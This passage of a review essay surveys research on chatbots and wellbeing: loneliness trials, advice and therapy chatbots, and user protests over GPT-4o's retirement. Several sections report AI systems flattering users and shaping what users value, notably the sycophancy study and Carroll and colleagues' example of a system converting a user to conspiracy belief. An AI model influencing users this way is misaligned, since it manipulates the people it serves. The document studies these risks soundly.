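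Problematic use involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite harm. Seeking reassurance doesn't meet that description by itself. A user who talks to her assistant about her sister every night might have a problem if she has tried to stop and failed, or if she has given up seeing friends to do it. *Digital addiction*, the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues, used "addiction" more loosely, to mean overuse caused by habit and weak self-control. Chatbots could cause a lot of this overuse without making anyone ill.

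The review is not exhaustive, and it interprets studies without pooling their results. It covers robots as well as chatbots, and the team had to check its sources again because the records of the original search were lost. It concludes that the evidence is missing, which leaves open whether chatbot addiction exists. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, although many researchers borrow the criteria for gambling or gaming. Other researchers already treat it as real. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, divide it into escapist roleplay, artificial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people can't stop asking questions. This kind of classification can help clinicians recognise people in trouble, but it doesn't measure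 how many there are.

### Talking about feelings

The topic of conversation slightly affected emotional health in Kirk and colleagues' main trial. After a month, people who discussed personal matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. Those who discussed personal matters found their conversations more engaging at first, but that advantage disappeared over the month.

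This could mean that the personal conversations did harm or that the political ones did good. To find out, the team compared both groups with people who had only one session. Those who discussed personal matters were no better or worse off than the single-session group, while those who debated policy were better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the drawback of talking to a model about feelings is that it takes time people could have put to better use.

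That interpretation is shaky because participants were not randomly assigned to the two trials. Both trials recruited from the same pool, but people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from those who sign up for a single session. If the people in the month-long trial were already improving, the personal conversations may have set them back. The difference between the two topics is more reliable because topics were randomly assigned.

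The 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found something similar. The trial randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups, and they used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each group used either text, a neutral professional voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice. Within each of these versions, one group talked about whatever they liked, one about a set personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, and one about a set impersonal topic, such as how history shaped technology.

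In Fang and colleagues' trial, people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversations made people rely on the model more. These results are compatible because the studies used different measures and comparisons. Fang and colleagues asked about distress at being without the chatbot, and compared personal topics with free choice, where people could also discuss feelings. Kirk and colleagues asked whether people acted on the model's advice and wished they could discuss problems with it, and compared personal topics with politics.

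Both voice versions of ChatGPT were associated with slightly less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text. The differences in loneliness were at most 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. They are also hard to interpret because the researchers adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT, which was itself affected by the version they had. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so someone who spent six minutes a day was typical of the engaging voice group but unusually keen for the text group. Comparing people with equal usage therefore means comparing different sorts of people, which randomisation is supposed to prevent.

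In this trial's most quoted result, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. However, the trial did not randomise how much time they spent. The analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start, but not for events during the month. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, even if ChatGPT is helping him.

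Few of these people were heavy users by ordinary standards either. Average use was just over five minutes a day and the highest was 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a chatbot.

Participants' average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did the time they spent with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so neither change can be attributed to it. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

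### A chatbot, a stranger and a journal

The strongest claims that chatbots relieve loneliness come from short experiments. In one experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people spent 15 minutes doing nothing, watching YouTube, or chatting with a chatbot, a chatbot posing as a human, or another participant. Chatting with the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as chatting with another participant, and more than watching YouTube. In a further study, an AI companion kept reducing people's loneliness over a week.

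People in the 15-minute experiment reported how lonely they felt at that moment, which is closer to momentary mood than to the loneliness of someone who has nobody to call. The comparison with a human also had a small flaw, because the system sent anyone it couldn't pair with another person within a minute to the chatbot that posed as a human. Whether this happened depended on how busy the site was, so it probably made little difference.

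A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) had a different result. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Some chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did.

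Yet the students who talked to Sam felt slightly less negative afterwards than those who wrote in the journal. A developer who measured only mood after each conversation would have considered Sam a success and missed that, after two weeks, its users were as lonely as the students who had written a sentence a day in a journal.

Sam also showed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of empathy from Sam can't explain the result. The researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it, and students showed Sam much less empathy than they showed one another. A simpler explanation is that the other student could become a friend. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at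 the end. The partners also lived near the same campus and had both just left home, so they weren't strangers in the way two anonymous people online are. The trial is therefore better evidence for the value of a possible friend than for the value of texting a human in general.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion app Replika over three weeks with word games, a harmless daily activity that involved nobody else. On average, Replika had no detectable effect on people's social lives.

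These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared chatbots with different things. In an invented example, loneliness falls over two weeks by 1 point among people who do nothing in particular, by 2 points among those who write in a journal or talk to a chatbot, and by 5 points among those who text another student. Four accurate studies could then report different results. One with no comparison group would report that loneliness fell by 2 points after people started using the chatbot. One that compared the chatbot with doing nothing would find a benefit of 1 point, one that compared it with journaling would find no benefit, and one that compared it with texting another student would find the chatbot 3 points worse.

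Whether an assistant benefits a particular user depends on what she would otherwise have done. For the woman who quarrelled with her sister, an hour with an assistant may well be better than an evening spent brooding. But if she would otherwise have phoned a friend, the UBC result suggests that she is losing something, even when the assistant is kinder than the friend would have been.

### People who already have AI companions

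Most people who rely on companion chatbots chose to use them rather than being assigned to by a researcher. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. They measured wellbeing with six questions, on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging, and collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 of the participants.

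Only 12% of users said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their favourite chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". People with fewer confidants were more likely to want companionship from a chatbot and more willing to tell it personal things.

Zhang and colleagues found that users who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, and that this gap was wider among people who used chatbots more intensively. The gap widened because heavier use went with higher wellbeing among the other users, with a coefficient of 0.30. Companionship users reported about the same wellbeing whether they used chatbots heavily or lightly, with a coefficient of 0.30 − 0.31, or roughly zero.

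Among the companionship users, those more willing to confide in a chatbot reported lower wellbeing (−0.30), whereas among everyone else the relationship was slightly positive (0.08). The researchers call the negative relationship striking in an account by Stanford University (2026), because confiding in other people usually goes with higher wellbeing. They suggest that a chatbot can't confide in return and may respond badly to painful subjects.

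Existing distress may explain the pattern more simply. Many of the most revealing conversations were about emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in that state have more to confide and already have lower wellbeing, whatever the chatbot does. The pattern was also clear only when the team grouped people by their stated main reason for using chatbots, which put about 130 users in the companionship group. When the team grouped people by how they described their favourite chatbot, the pattern was weaker and could have been due to chance.

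Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a companion chatbot raises every user's wellbeing by 3 points on a 100-point scale, but that users start at 40 while everyone else is at 60. A survey would find the users at 43, 17 points below everyone else, and a careless reader would conclude that the chatbot had harmed them. Zhang and colleagues state that their data can't establish cause and effect. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests a causal effect that the study doesn't establish.

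Following the same people for longer helps researchers see what changed first. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research led by Aalto University in Finland that looked at users over two years, far longer than any of the trials. The research found short-term comfort, but also signs that seeking emotional support from a companion can draw people away from important relationships. But these users had also chosen to use a companion, and a person may turn to one because a relationship is already failing.

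Trials and surveys also reach different people. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of British adults, Fang and colleagues' participants were moderately lonely on average, and most of the UBC students were rarely lonely. People who aren't lonely can't become much less lonely, so a benefit is hard to detect. The surveys reach people with more to gain, but only after they have chosen to use a chatbot.

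Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist and the UBC study's senior author, thinks AI companions could still be valuable for isolated people such as some elderly adults, who have fewer chances than students to meet people. Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence of this, but chatbot companionship did not appear to weaken the link between having few confidants and low wellbeing. However, three-quarters of their participants were 35 or under. A housebound 80-year-old is in a different position, because her realistic alternative to a chatbot may be television.

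## Trials of advice, therapy and everyday use

Most people use assistants for practical questions, such as whether to take a job or what to cook, rather than for company. Any lasting effect on their wellbeing depends on what they do with the answer and what they would have done without it. To measure that effect, researchers have to follow up with them after the conversation.

### Twenty minutes of advice

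*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a July 2025 experiment in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed a hobby. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured wellbeing before the conversation, just after it, and again two to three weeks later, when about 95% of participants came back.

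By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. People were not much more cautious about serious problems, as 62% of those who rated theirs very severe said they had followed the advice. Some of them may have planned to do the same thing anyway.

The team combined ten questionnaires, covering subjects such as mood, sleep and anxiety, into one wellbeing score. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, after adjusting for their starting scores. At the follow-up the gap was 0.02, which could easily be due to chance.

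People felt better straight after the hobby chat, probably because talking about gardening for 20 minutes is more pleasant than talking about a bad boss. A developer who chose between the two conversations by immediate mood would therefore pick the hobby chat. Follow-up scores did not differ measurably between the two, so these results give a hedonist a slight reason to prefer the hobby chat. But people who bring a problem to an assistant have usually asked for help with it, and a pleasant change of subject would not give them that help.

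The advice may still have been useful, even though the trial found no lasting difference. Every participant talked to an AI model, so the trial didn't test how people would have fared without a conversation. A small average benefit can also include large benefits for a few people. Suppose that one person in ten got advice that raised their wellbeing by 0.3, and the other nine did no better or worse than the hobby group. The average would rise by only 0.03, which is within the range the trial could not rule out, since the average benefit could have been as high as 0.04. Career advice may also take months to help.

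A general wellbeing score may also miss progress on one problem. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot built to change how people think about a breakup, and measured distress about the breakup itself. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 in the control group. This is a small advantage, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and it comes from an exploratory analysis of 173 people. The advantage was larger one week after the session.

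Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked people with relevant experience, including teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, to compare replies to Reddit posts about self-discipline without knowing who wrote them. The raters ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies, by a wider margin when asked about long-term benefit. These rankings are a more considered form of approval and are quicker to collect than evidence of what helped, but they are still predictions. Luettgau and colleagues' results are a reason to check such predictions against what happens to people who take the advice.

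### Two weeks without an assistant

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied the effects of AI assistants by having people stop using them. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from any device.

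Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Although participants were not using it for companionship, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. They reported spending more time socialising too, and although the average difference could be due to chance, it grew over the two weeks. Their mood did not improve, so a developer who tracked only mood would have missed these changes.

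The most likely explanation is that people ask an assistant things they would otherwise have asked someone else. When participants described how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned asking friends, family or colleagues for help they would have sought from AI, such as a recipe. Another 42% reported little or no change. An assistant that gives an excellent recipe may therefore replace a phone call to someone's mother, and no one could tell this from the conversation.

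The effect, 0.10 standard deviations, is small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The estimate is also uncertain, because the team designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more.

Participants reported their own loneliness and knew how long they had gone without AI, so some may have expected two weeks of abstinence to help and answered accordingly. But if expectation were the whole explanation, they would probably have reported better moods too.

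More people also dropped out of the one-day group. In that group 74% completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the 14-day group, who could earn $80 for abstaining while the others earned $5.71. If the extra dropouts had become less lonely than the people who stayed, losing them would make abstinence look better than it was. They would have had to improve by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed to produce the whole effect. That seems unlikely, but a smaller bias is possible.

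The results may not apply to people who would refuse to stop using AI. Of 7,900 ChatGPT users screened, 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The screening excluded people whose work depends on an assistant, and perhaps those who rely on one most for comfort. Those who took part may also have done worse work without AI, which the trial would not have detected because it measured how long they worked but not how well.

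Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered. They also reported using AI less than the other group did. They might have preferred to use it less after trying life without it, which would be some evidence about what they endorse on reflection. But only 326 people shared their ChatGPT records, which showed no significant difference in use between the groups.

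### Repeated advice about relationships

Assistants increasingly remember what users tell them, which could make their advice more useful or make users more attached. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, giving GPT-4o people's background and questionnaire answers raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People given this personalized advice also had slightly higher wellbeing at follow-up than people given unpersonalized advice, though no higher than the hobby group.

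*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of personalisation, analysed data from 992 people who discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The model had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long survey for another, and no prior information about the people in a third.

All three groups felt closer to the model with each session and found it more useful and competent. Personalisation made no significant difference to any of these trends. A company that added memory to its assistant and saw these ratings rise over five days might credit memory for a rise that would have happened anyway. Five days may also be too short to see where such ratings settle, since the warmest models in Kirk and colleagues' trial became less engaging over 20 sessions.

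At the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking people fell in two of the groups, but not in the group whose model used the survey. Every group talked to AI, so the conversations may not have caused the fall. Five days of thinking about difficult relationships could also have made people warier of confiding in others.

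The team also asked people whether they regretted what they had shared or decided, which comes closer to measuring reflective endorsement than most trials do. Personalisation had no detectable effect on regret. But participants answered right after the last session, and someone may not regret telling an assistant about her marriage until she sees how it uses the information.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared versions of GPT-4o that affirmed users' views, stayed neutral or challenged them. They recruited 1,400 Americans and analysed results from 1,364, most of whom had 12 conversations with one of these versions over three weeks. Many of the topics involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

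People with the flattering version felt better after each conversation than people with the neutral one. They also felt more understood, and increasingly so, even though the model remembered nothing from earlier sessions. They spent just as much time with other people but were less satisfied with those interactions, rating their satisfaction 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This seems to be because they compared other people with the model, which they felt understood them almost as well as the people in their lives did.

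If this happened to the user who quarrelled with her sister, reply A would lead her to enjoy seeing her friends a little less, though she would see them just as often. Neither her mood after the conversation nor how often she saw her friends would reveal the change. However, the difference is only 0.19 points, and satisfaction was not one of the study's primary outcomes. The flattering version had no detectable effect on people's emotional wellbeing more broadly.

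The single-session experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with condemnation. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with a neutral conversation. One flattering conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. The two teams measured different things, but the result suggests that condemnation accounted for part of the large effects Cheng and colleagues found.

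Letting users choose a style would not remove the problem. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Chatbots built as therapy

Some developers build assistants to bring about a lasting change, such as less depression. The best-known example is Therabot, from Dartmouth College. Michael Heinz and colleagues trained it on expert-written dialogues modelled on sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

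Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) describes a trial of the chatbot Therabot in 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. About half got Therabot at once, with daily prompts for four weeks and optional use for four more. The others waited eight weeks for access. Over the first four weeks, depression scores fell by 6.13 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 2.63 in the waiting-list group.

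By week eight, depression scores had fallen by 7.93 points among people using Therabot and 4.22 points among those on the waiting list, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial. The waiting-list group improved more than half as much as the Therabot group, perhaps because many people join a trial when they feel at their worst. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, but some of that improvement would probably have happened without Therabot. The advantage of 3.7 points over waiting is still substantial. For anxiety, Therabot's advantage was about 0.8 standard deviations at both four and eight weeks.

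Staff read Therabot's replies after they were sent, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, from Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the centre behind the trial, calls for future trials to compare Therabot with an active alternative.

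A stronger comparison can change a trial's conclusion. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, randomly assigned 540 Americans with anxiety or depression to either a conversational therapy app or a digital workbook with the same CBT exercises. The researchers worked for Limbic, which makes the app. Over six weeks, the app group opened their program 2.4 times as often as the workbook group and used it for 3.8 times as long, but symptoms improved about equally in both groups.

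A developer aiming at engagement would have called the app a clear success. People who chose its guided sessions did improve more, but they may also have been the most motivated. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a 30-day pilot with 45 students, also found clearer differences in engagement than in self-reported wellbeing. Students kept up their mindfulness practice in 71% of weeks with a purpose-built chatbot, 53% with a web page and 42% with a general chatbot.

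In pooled trials, chatbots moderately reduced depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines ten trials with 1,301 people and finds that chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than the comparison conditions did. Across eight trials, they had almost no effect on anxiety. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* reports a similar figure for depression, 0.43, among adolescents and young adults.

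Many of these trials tested older chatbots that follow scripts or select prewritten replies, so the averages may not apply to systems like Therabot. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* estimates that chatbots built on language models improve depression by 0.41 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a worsening of 0.73 to an improvement of 1.55. Results also vary widely between trials. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pools 11 trials with 2,220 people and calculates that the true effect in a new setting could range from a large benefit to a moderate harm.

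As with loneliness, people who are already well have less room to improve. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellbeing app that people at several universities used for 5 to 20 minutes a week. It found very small gains (about 0.04 standard deviations) in positive feelings and general wellbeing, and no significant change in depression or anxiety.

Follow-up is usually short as well. Malgaroli (2025) followed 305 users of a mental health chatbot for up to ten weeks, which is longer than the Therabot trial, but had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the users would have improved without the chatbot.

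### General and purpose-built systems

The two trials can't show that Therabot helped people because its developers aimed at recovery, or that GPT-4o had no lasting benefit because nobody built it to have one. The trials differed in almost everything else. Luettgau and colleagues gave ordinary adults 20 minutes with GPT-4o and compared them with people who also talked to it. Therabot's users had clinical symptoms, spent about six hours with it over the trial, and did better than people on a waiting list.

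In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no treatment. They asked both chatbot groups to have three conversations a week for three weeks. On the main depression questionnaire, the therapy chatbot group did better than the untreated group by 0.47 standard deviations, and the ChatGPT group did better by 0.44. Neither chatbot had a significant advantage on a second depression scale or on measures of anxiety or wellbeing.

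The difference between the two chatbots was close to zero, but with 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the trial could have missed a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. That is nearly as large as the benefit of either chatbot over no treatment. The trial also ended when the conversations did, so it can't show which benefit would have lasted longer. The researchers told the ChatGPT group to talk to ChatGPT as they would to an AI therapist, about whatever was bothering them, so they were already using a general assistant for a therapeutic purpose.

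None of this evidence shows what would happen if a company trained an assistant on how users felt weeks later. Therabot learned from examples of good therapy, and its developers measured only afterwards whether people recovered. This is closer to the role-based approach, in which an assistant follows the standards of a good therapist. Therabot's users had also signed up for help with their symptoms, so they had agreed to the goal. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has not asked for help with loneliness, even if Zhao and colleagues are right that getting the recipe from ChatGPT leaves her slightly lonelier.

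## Whether endorsement can be trusted when the assistant shapes it

Critics of wellbeing targets warn that training an assistant on what users endorse months later could reward it for changing their standards, so that they approve of lives they would once have regretted. Informed-desire theory doesn't remove this risk, because a user can know every relevant fact about her life and still judge it by values the assistant gave her.

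### One life, three verdicts

In this invented example, the user who quarrelled with her sister has 30 free evenings a month and spends each with either other people or her assistant. In January she values an evening with people at 10 points and one with the assistant at 4. The assistant is good company, and it often tells her that her friends don't understand her. By December she values an evening with people at 3 and one with the assistant at 8, and she spends 5 evenings with people and 25 with the assistant.

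Without that influence she would have become slightly more solitary anyway. She would have valued people at 8 and the assistant at 5, and divided her evenings equally. Multiplying the evenings of each kind by their value and adding the results gives her verdict on a month:

| Values used to judge | Month with the influence | Month without it |
|---|---|---|
| Her values in January | 150 | 210 |
| Her influenced values in December | 215 | 165 |
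| The values she would have had in December | 165 | 195 |

The month with the influence is better only when judged by her influenced values. But a developer who surveys users in December would get a score of 215 if the assistant had changed her values and 195 if it had not, so training on those scores would favour changing them.

The numbers don't prove that the influence was bad. They would fit equally well if she used to spend her evenings drinking with people who mocked her, and came to prefer learning Italian with the assistant. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the same point about their own examples in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, where changing the story but not the mathematics can make objectionable influence seem welcome.

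### Which values an assistant should serve

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward function, a numerical statement of what a person values. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change over time, including in response to the AI system's actions. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He loses 100 points by his original values when he sees the first one, but it turns him into a believer, who gains 100 points from each one after that. A system that maximises his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

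The paper compares eight ways of choosing whose values count, including these five:

| Whose values count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | The system displeases her briefly to make her easier to please later |
| Those she has at the end | The system gains from any change that makes her approve |
| Those she had at the start | The system holds her to values she would have outgrown |
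| Those she would have had without the system | The system has no reason to help her improve on them |
| All of them, if each prefers the system's behaviour to its doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary preference training to using the values a user ends up with, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Using the values a user starts with can also do harm, though it sounds safer. A therapy chatbot that did so would encourage a client's unhealthy ways of thinking if he endorsed them when he signed up. This approach could also change people for the worse. In a case adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. By his starting values, the assistant should push him into that life and keep him there.

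Carroll and colleagues find that all eight options either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic because people usually help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want and propose limits on how they do it. One limit is that the person must not reject what happened, judging by her final values. The influence on the user would easily meet this condition, so other limits have to protect her. The most relevant one restricts how far and how fast a system may move someone's values from where they would otherwise have been. In December, the user's values for evenings with people and evenings with the assistant are 5 and 3 points from their uninfluenced levels, a total of 8. A limit of 4 would rule out that influence.

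Kanwal and Tran also want systems to avoid making people's factual beliefs less accurate. This standard would count against the assistant if the user's friends do understand her well.

Someone still has to choose the limit and decide what to compare the system with. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, since a good teacher is supposed to change what students care about. They also concede that leaving people alone is a poor standard when their circumstances have already distorted what they want.

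### Sour grapes and changed selves

Philosophers call wants that change to fit a person's circumstances adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) models these on the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour, without noticing why he stopped wanting them. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, and with learning from experience. Someone who has lived in both town and country and prefers the town will probably still prefer it when both are available, whereas the fox might want the grapes again if he could reach them.

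The man who let his friendships lapse and now spends his evenings with a chatbot could be like either. If he stopped caring about his friends as they stopped inviting him, and would care again if they resumed, his contentment resembles the fox's. On Elster's account, the man's verdict carries little weight until he has had a real chance to choose the alternative.

In 2000, Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in southern India whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see it as wrong. She concluded that we cannot judge whether a life is going well by contentment alone, and that we need an independent standard, such as her list of capabilities. In her example, outside influence made people's judgment more trustworthy, so judgments formed without such influence are not always better.

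However, the label "adaptive" is easy to misuse. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that when people dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives by calling their contentment adaptive, they assume, without showing it, that disability makes a life worse. Critics who dismiss every contented user of a companion chatbot make a similar assumption.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they value. In her imaginary example, everyone who has become a vampire says it is wonderful, but they are judging by a vampire's tastes. Having a child is a real example. Paul suggested that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

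This lets neither the January user nor the December user overrule the other, but it makes it important that the January user had a choice. Preventing all such changes would also be a mistake. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that anchoring people to their current values may keep them from transformative experiences. Paul and Sunstein pointed out in 2019 that these experiences are also a problem for nudges meant to make people better off "as judged by themselves", because a nudge can change someone's values so that she approves of it.

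The British philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people give weight to the values of their past, present and future selves and choose whatever has the highest weighted total. With just the January and December selves, the total is

total = (1 − w) × January verdict + w × December verdict

where w is the weight of the December self. Each December self judges the month she actually gets. With equal weights, the influenced month scores 182.5 (the average of 150 and 215) and the uninfluenced month scores 202.5 (the average of 210 and 195). The influenced month wins only if the December self has more than three-quarters of the weight.

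Pettigrew's proposal is about how people should choose for themselves, and it protects them less well against a system that gains from changing them. If the assistant got the user to value an evening with it at 12 instead of 8, her December verdict would rise to 315, and the formula would favor the influenced month for any w above one-third. A developer using this formula would also need to restrict how the assistant may shape the future self whose verdict the formula counts.

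### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", meaning that a companion's identity depended on the model. Another complained that losing GPT-4o without notice had hurt a creative business.

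Many users objected to losing the choice. One post compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. Of the 31 posts that described the change in the most coercive terms, such as "forced", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the others. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters thought but not how common their views were.

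OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but some business and education customers kept it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). But most users could not choose it because they had no paid subscription, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

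The campaign continued in October 2026, when supporters asked OpenAI to release the trained model, but not its training data or methods, for others to run. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, quotes one supporter who insisted that the campaign was not stubbornness, delusion or illness.

There are at least three explanations for such loyalty. GPT-4o may have suited these users better than its replacements. They may have disliked losing something familiar, as people often do. Or GPT-4o, which was known for pleasing people, may have shaped what these users wanted from an assistant. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement.

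Some evidence points away from the third explanation. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts on X from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that people wanted to keep GPT-4o partly because they judged its replacements inadequate and partly because of the value they had built up over long use. A language model classified the posts, so the categories are rough. Users also complained in November 2026 when OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6 (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*), so protest at losing a model is not unique to GPT-4o. The assistant may still have influenced these users, because people can give good reasons for a preference that flattery helped to create.

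### Grief after an update

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues of 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. The posts came from the 30 days before and after a major change to each chatbot. Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about loss also increased, and some users described their chatbot as gone or as having become someone else.

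About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These are shares of the posts about loss, so they are weak evidence about typical users. The researchers counted words and did not diagnose anyone. Some of the rise in negative posts may also have come from people who seldom posted until they had a complaint.

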